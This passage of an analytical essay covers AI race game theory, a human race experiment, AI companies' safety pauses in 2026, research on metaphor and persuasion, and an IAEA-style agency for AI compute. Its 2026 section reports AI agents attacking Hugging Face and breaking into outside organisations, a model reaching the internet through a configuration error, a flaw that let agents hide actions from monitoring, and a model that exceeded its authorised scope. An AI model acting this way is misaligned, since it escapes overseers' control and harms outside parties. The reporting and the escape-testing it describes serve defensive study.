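- If the disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), they can't sustain pacing. Racing together is more profitable than pacing together, even after allowing for the chance of disaster.
- If the rate is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*a*, they may either race or pace. Both would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about simply by slowing down, because the other may keep going.
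- If the rate is above (1 − *g*)*a*, they won't both race forever. Even against a rival that never slowed down, a firm in the lead could gain by staying level with safety for a short time before racing again.

In one of the paper's examples, *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the two boundaries at disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. If one period is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, these rates mean a 39% and a 63% chance of disaster per period. The boundaries are this high because profits in the example nearly triple every period when both firms race.

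So Shah's argument holds when the danger is great enough, and the reader's reply holds when the danger is small compared with the profits. In between, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, so their firms are probably more reckless than people who also fear for their lives.

Their finding about information is the opposite of the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. If a firm can hide a new system for some time before releasing it, it can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating on a slowdown more tempting. The two results differ because the teams in the older model choose only once. They can use what they know about a rival's ability to decide how much risk to take, but they can't respond if the rival speeds up. AI companies make many decisions over several years, so the newer result seems to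 fit them better.

Gan (2026), in the preprint *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons companies race. Each wants to win, and each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Gan models three companies with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from an example by AI Futures Project. In the model, a common limit on research would cut this chance to about 6%. If each company instead cared about the danger to all three but still wanted to win, the model gives about three fifths of that reduction. If the companies stopped competing for first place but still counted only their own share of the danger, it gives about nine tenths. These figures illustrate the argument and don't estimate the real risk, but they suggest that making companies more afraid of disaster would leave much of the problem unsolved.

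### An experiment with human players

Players in these models calculate their choices, so it helps to see how real people play. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play a race game in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Every unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

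The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A player's risk tolerance in a separate test didn't predict their choices either. But players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead.

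The researchers looked for those patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need confirming. The effect of position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone. But it does count against the idea that people reliably become more careful as the danger to themselves grows. If companies behave like these players, the main worry is the company that is losing.

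### What AI companies did in 2026

The companies' conduct in 2026 is more direct evidence. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

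Shah, who works for a competitor, defends changing such policies in general. He told Wiblin that he opposes firm commitments because researchers keep changing their minds about what is safe. A few years ago, many of them wanted to train models on plenty of writing about AI safety so that the models could help with it. Many now prefer to remove such writing from the training data, partly because it could teach a model how to get around its safeguards. A company that had promised to include it would now be bound to keep doing so. This is a good reason for flexible promises about methods, but it doesn't explain a change that depends on how far ahead a company is, since the danger is the same whether or not the company is leading.

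OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. It said in an August post that it had halted some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. METR and Redwood Research later reported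 other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence of caution than a pause in training, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and customers could have compared it with rival products within weeks.

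In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to match it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House. Gan writes that each company is to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

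The next large step came two months later. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in the main training of Anthropic's next flagship model, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay and the company wanted stronger safeguards first. It moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which he admitted would make up for some of the delay. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, raising $81.3 billion, so it had many new investors who might dislike the delay.

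Amodei also asked for laws that would bind everyone. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, lists compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system may become. By 2 December, there were no new laws or real enforcement.

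### How much restraint this amounts to

OpenAI withheld a finished model, and Anthropic delayed a new one without an accident forcing it to. Both companies were competing for customers and investors at the time, and no law required either decision. These decisions contradict the crudest prediction about races, that competitors will abandon any precaution that slows them down.

The delays were short, however. The best score on Epoch's index of AI capability has been rising by about 15 points a year, so six weeks of progress amounts to less than two points. Most of the pauses also followed a failure, as NASA's did after the Apollo fire. Anthropic's policy change in February is unusually direct evidence that competition weakens precautions, because the new policy makes a pause depend on the company's lead over its competitors.

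One company's precautions may also achieve little if the others carry on. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies nearly stops its capability research, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power that they use for research from 50% to only 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Audits like those in the accord help somewhat if they make companies do more safety research. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every company's computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54% if they still race, and to 4% if they also follow a common limit on speed.

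The companies' motives are disputed. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies can afford to follow such rules and small ones can't. He may be right about the effect, but a company that only wanted to burden its rivals wouldn't need to delay its own model. The companies may instead expect worse regulation if they cause a disaster, or they may be frightened. Their actions so far fit all of these explanations.

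Shah suggests a more mundane explanation than racing for slow progress on safety. He advises outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, even though he thinks they do care. A model has to meet about a hundred requirements at once, such as speed, languages and following instructions, and a change that improves safety may upset several of the others. Staff can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. If Shah is right, some precautions would be missing even without a race.

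### Is it an arms race?

*Racing to the Precipice* uses "arms race" for any contest in which developers can get ahead by neglecting safety. To most people, the phrase also suggests enemies who build weapons to use against each other, and who are safer if they have more of them.

That picture fits AI companies badly. OpenAI doesn't train models in order to destroy Anthropic, and a company that falls behind loses customers but doesn't risk a military attack. A government can regulate two companies in its own country, but no authority can do the same for two nuclear powers. Having more missiles than an enemy might at least deter an attack, but a lead in AI offers no protection if the main danger is losing control of one's own system. In that case, the company with the most capable system has the most dangerous one to control.

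Describing AI development as a race may also help to cause one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier work warning that talk of a race may undermine cooperation. Players in their own study took more risks after seeing an opponent take one. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race or pace themselves depending on what they expect of each other. If talk of a race convinces each firm that the other will never slow down, that could be enough to start a race both would rather avoid.

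Defenders of the phrase can point out that states are competing too. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists global competition among the obstacles to a slowdown, along with profit and opposition from Trump, whose administration doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China. AI systems that can break into computer networks have military uses, so for governments the comparison with weapons is fairly literal. It also captures the problem of trust, since each side would have to check that the other had slowed down, as in arms control.

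In August, the technology writer Siegler (2026) insisted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that AI development is a race, but compared that summer's lull to a caution flag in Formula One. When officials wave the flag, drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. The comparison shows that competitors can race hard and still accept limits, provided the limits apply to all of them at once. Siegler noted the most important difference, that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. They also have no officials who can disqualify them.

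The comparison would be clearer if writers said which part of it they meant. "Companies take more risks because they fear falling behind" is a claim about incentives, and the policy change in February supports it. "The United States and China each want AI for military advantage" is a different claim, which could be true even if every company were careful. Neither claim rules out a slowdown, since the superpowers agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air.

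### Differences that affect how careful developers will be

Governments ran the bomb programmes, while private companies build the leading AI systems. This should make precautions easier to enforce, because a government can inspect a company, fine it or block a product. But companies can't simply agree to slow down, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Gan notes that even the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns. Two governments negotiating a treaty don't face that obstacle.

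Companies also earn money from AI while they are still developing it. A hydrogen bomb brought in no revenue, but each new model can be sold within months, so companies can profit from even a small lead. This revenue can also make a pause cheaper, because a company that stops training for six weeks can keep selling its existing models and use the spare computing power to serve more customers. Customers may leave a company whose systems harm them, though this protects only against harms that customers notice and that leave them able to choose another supplier.

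Software is much easier to copy than a bomb. Anyone who stole a model's files could run it on suitable computers without repeating the training, whereas a stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium. Anthropic has begun to train sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder. Copying could weaken the motive to race, because a lead is worth less if it doesn't last. In an idealised version of Gan's model, every company publishes its findings at once, so nobody can get ahead, and all of them slow down as much as they would under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and publication would also help developers who don't intend to slow down. A careful company that withholds its own model can't recall a similar one that another company has released for anyone to download.

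The last difference is that developers have no agreed way to calculate the danger. The physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air mostly agreed on the answer, but estimates for AI vary enormously. Among those Gan cites, the median AI researcher in surveys puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, a group of forecasters puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and AI Futures Project gives 75% for development at full speed. These figures describe somewhat different events, but that can't explain the whole gap. Gan's model doesn't work for the lowest estimates, because below about 12% it can't reproduce the level of racing that it assumes.

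This disagreement makes the threat of shared ruin a weaker deterrent, because a company is restrained only by the danger it believes in. Suppose the true risk is 20%, and five companies would each stop if they thought it was above 10%. If each has an 80% chance of correctly judging that the risk is above 10%, and their judgements are independent, the chance that all five stop is 0.8^5, or about 33%. About two times in three, at least one company continues because it believes the risk is acceptable, and the others must decide whether to let it get ahead.

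## Do comparisons change what the public and policymakers believe about AI?

Matthew Barnett complains that people mistake comparisons for arguments. His complaint matters most if comparisons change people's minds, which psychologists have tested more thoroughly for crime than for AI.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read a version that called crime a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that called it a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were identical. When asked how to reduce crime, 74% of those who had read about a beast suggested mainly enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest preferred social reform, such as better schools. Only 3%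 said the metaphor had influenced them, and most said the statistics had.

In a second experiment, with 253 people online, the two versions of the report differed by a single word. The gap was almost as large, at 71% for the beast group and 54% for the virus group. The researchers then removed the metaphor from the report and asked people to give a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading it. The two groups' results were almost the same (64% and 65%), so thinking of a beast wasn't enough to change people's recommendations. In another version, people chose which issue to investigate before making a recommendation, and 40% of the beast group chose police or prisons, against 22% of the virus group. The gap disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report, which suggests that an early metaphor changes how people interpret what they read next.

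Thibodeau and Boroditsky also reported that their metaphors shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points in two of the experiments, while Republicans and other Americans differed by only about 8 points. If those results were typical, changing one word could affect readers' answers more than their politics does.

### Trouble repeating the result

The experiments had no neutral version of the report, so they couldn't show whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had changed people's answers. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added a version that called crime a "problem". It reported four experiments, with 253 Dutch participants in the first and 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans in the others. Participants ranked five policies, as in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013),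 where the metaphor still affected answers when people chose from a list.

This time the metaphor had no detectable effect in any experiment. On a scale from 0 (a person's top two policies were both reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement), the averages in the largest experiment were 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the problem version. In the two experiments that asked for people's preferences both before and after reading, people favoured enforcement more after reading any version. A difference between the questions may explain part of this change, because the first was about crime in the country's ten largest cities and the second was about a city with soaring crime.

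Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. In 2011, people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform. By 2014, a new group rated them as closer to reform, but Steen and colleagues had counted them as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified that policy and combined part of Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own. They found that 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group chose enforcement. Under the old classification, the same data had shown the beast group choosing enforcement less often than the virus group. The result is fragile because it depends on how one policy is classified, although independent ratings supported the change.

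They also ran a cleaner test that left out the disputed policy and asked 521 people to choose between more police patrols and better education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. Among Republicans, 70.7% chose patrols, compared with 48.8% of Democrats. Party therefore made almost three times as much difference as the metaphor, which contradicts the most striking claim from 2011.

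The two teams' results are compatible if the effect is real but small. Steen's largest experiment had about 350 people per metaphor. With groups that size, researchers have a good chance of detecting a gap of 11 percentage points, but they would miss one of 5 points about three times in four.

Across 91 experiments on political issues more broadly, with nearly 35,000 participants, the average effect of a metaphor compared with a neutral description was 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 54th. The average was 0.04 when experiments changed only a few metaphorical words, and 0.22 when the comparison organised the whole description, as when a news story treats an election as a military campaign. Smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, so some that found little effect may have gone unpublished. A long essay that compares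 AI with the atomic bomb is more like the election story than the single word "beast", but its effect is still likely to be modest.

### Experiments on AI itself

The evidence about AI is thin. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Some versions described AI in human terms, including a passage about how models "think" and make decisions. Others presented the same content in mechanical terms, with "mechanisms" in place of thinking. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

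The human terms made no substantial difference to the answers. Hou and colleagues note that two earlier studies, which tested humanlike or trust-related wording, also found no overall effect on how people judged AI products. But a separate group of 97 people did change their views after reading articles warning of catastrophe, so the lack of an effect in the main groups wasn't simply due to readers being unwilling to change their minds in a single session. One of those articles said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, but the articles contained many other warnings, so nobody can tell how much that comparison contributed.

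*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the metaphors that people themselves use for AI. People who thought of AI as a friend, a teacher or a library tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it. The most common metaphors explained 3% of the variation in trust and 2% of the variation in willingness to use AI, beyond what other factors explained. But this doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust, because someone who already trusts AI has more reason to call it a friend.

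Neither study varied the comparisons that people argue about, such as nuclear weapons and electricity. A direct test would give everyone the same facts about AI, then tell one group that AI is like nuclear weapons, tell another that it is like electricity, and give a third no comparison. Researchers would then ask how dangerous AI is and whether governments should regulate it. If about half of people support regulation, the experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between groups. It would still measure only the effect of a single reading. Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure could have effects that a single session wouldn't show, though in real life people also hear rival comparisons.

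### Munich, Korea and Vietnam

Comparisons could have a large effect on policy even if their average effect on the public is small, since a few officials can make a decision that affects millions of people. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how comparisons with earlier crises influenced the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965. One was Munich, where Britain and France agreed in 1938 to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he later seized more territory. Another was Korea, where an American-led force drove back a communist invasion in 1950, but China entered the war as that force approached the Chinese border.

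Sceptics suspect that leaders decide first and then pick a historical comparison to justify the decision. Khong replied that President Johnson's advisers used these comparisons in private too, where they had less need to persuade the public. He also argued that the comparison with Korea explains *how* the United States fought. The comparison with Munich implied only that it should resist, while the one with Korea implied that it could succeed but should avoid provoking China. This fits Johnson's choice to increase the bombing gradually and keep ground troops out of North Vietnam, rather than withdraw or attack the North with much greater force.

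In 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, had challenged the comparison between Vietnam and Korea. South Korea had a stable government and the United States had fought there with United Nations backing, but neither was true in South Vietnam. North Korea had also sent an army openly across a border, whereas much of the fighting in South Vietnam was an insurgency. These differences affected the chance of winning, so they should have weakened the argument. Khong thought officials tended to choose comparisons by surface likeness, as Gentner's students did when they recalled stories.

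Khong's evidence is more detailed than a survey but less controlled. Nobody can test whether Johnson would have made the same decisions in 1965 if his advisers had never heard of Korea, and he had other reasons to fight in Vietnam, including fear of looking weak at home.

### Comparisons in AI policy

No comparable study of private decisions exists for AI, but researchers have catalogued the comparisons in use. According to Making Science Public's *ai metaphor studies an overview* (2025), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas sorts 55 analogies into five categories in his review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like…*: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what effects it might have. Maas argues that such comparisons matter at every stage from invention to lawmaking, including when researchers decide which effects to study and when courts apply old laws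 to new technology.

The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives two examples from Maas's review, AI as a "critical strategic asset" and AI as a "generally enabling technology". Both descriptions can be accurate, but a government that sees AI as a strategic asset will probably think about keeping it from rivals, while one that sees it as an enabling technology will think about helping firms adopt it. Maas's review shows how a comparison could steer policy, but it doesn't measure how often one has.

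Some comparisons suggest what kind of institution should oversee AI. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation lists calls for a Food and Drug Administration for AI, a review board for uses of data and a Supreme Court for algorithms. The first assumes that a regulator can test AI before anyone sells it, as it can a medicine. The essay cites Munich, Korea and Vietnam to warn that no single comparison captures a new situation.

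### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for efforts to build superintelligence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the agency's inspection system the most frequently cited model for governing AI internationally. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) sets out the usual reasoning, which is that AI, like nuclear energy, has both peaceful and military uses, could cause a catastrophe and is beyond any one country's power to govern. Countries responded to nuclear energy by creating the IAEA in 1957 and strengthening its role through a treaty in 1968, so, on this reasoning, AI needs a similar body.

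Those features support international cooperation, but they don't show that inspections would work, which depends on what inspectors can find. As *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains, the IAEA checks that states aren't secretly building nuclear facilities. The agency can't punish anyone itself, but its inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

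Nuclear inspectors can do their job because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce and can be weighed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds similarities with advanced AI chips, which are expensive, countable and made by a small number of suppliers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system based on such similarities, in which authorities would track important components, check the identity of cloud customers and audit data centres. Tamper-resistant chips would report on their own use, and satellite images and electricity records could help reveal secret sites.

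| What inspectors need | Nuclear material | Advanced chips and data centres |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce ingredient | Few countries can enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Few companies can make the chips, but many chips are already in use |
| A meaningful quantity | Kilograms | Number of chips, though the number needed for a dangerous system changes |
| Signs of hidden activity | Radiation and traces of material | Heat and power use at large sites, but nothing for a border detector to pick up |
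| A way to tell peaceful from dangerous use | Level of enrichment | The same chips can train a dangerous system or run a harmless one |
| A reason for states to accept inspectors | Access to civilian nuclear technology | No agreed equivalent |

A serious problem with comparing chips to plutonium is that the number of chips needed could fall quickly. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb, and better designs have reduced that amount only modestly. Suppose that training a dangerous AI system takes 90,000 chips this year, and that better methods cut the number by two thirds every year. After three years, about 3,300 chips would be enough. An agency that still looked only for sites with 90,000 chips would miss almost every site that mattered. To find them, it would have to keep lowering its limit and inspect more and more ordinary data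 centres.

Counting chips also doesn't reveal what a finished system can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that inspectors of AI capabilities must be as capable as the people they inspect, while inspectors of physical material need not be. Someone with the right instruments can measure plutonium without knowing how to design a bomb, but someone testing an AI system has to know how to draw out its abilities, and the system may behave differently during the test. Inspectors could therefore get much of what they need to find large training projects from chips and data centres, but little of what they need to certify that a system is safe.

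The IAEA's record is also mixed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* credits it with uncovering Iran's undeclared nuclear facilities in the early 2000s and finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. But an Iranian exile group had exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz before inspectors visited it, and North Korea left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. Inspections can give other countries time to respond, but can't ensure that those countries respond effectively. The nuclear system also took decades to build, and AI could change a great deal in that time.

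*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that critics who list such differences overlook uses of the comparison that don't depend on AI resembling nuclear technology. The IAEA shows, for example, that rival states can agree to let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites. Designers can also use the differences to identify which parts of the nuclear system they would have to replace.

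It isn't clear whether the nuclear comparison led people to propose an agency, or whether people who already wanted international control chose a comparison that already included one. Khong's method suggests checking whether officials copied a rule that suits plutonium but not chips, such as a fixed limit on quantity. Copying such a rule would be a sign that the comparison influenced their decision and not just their speeches.
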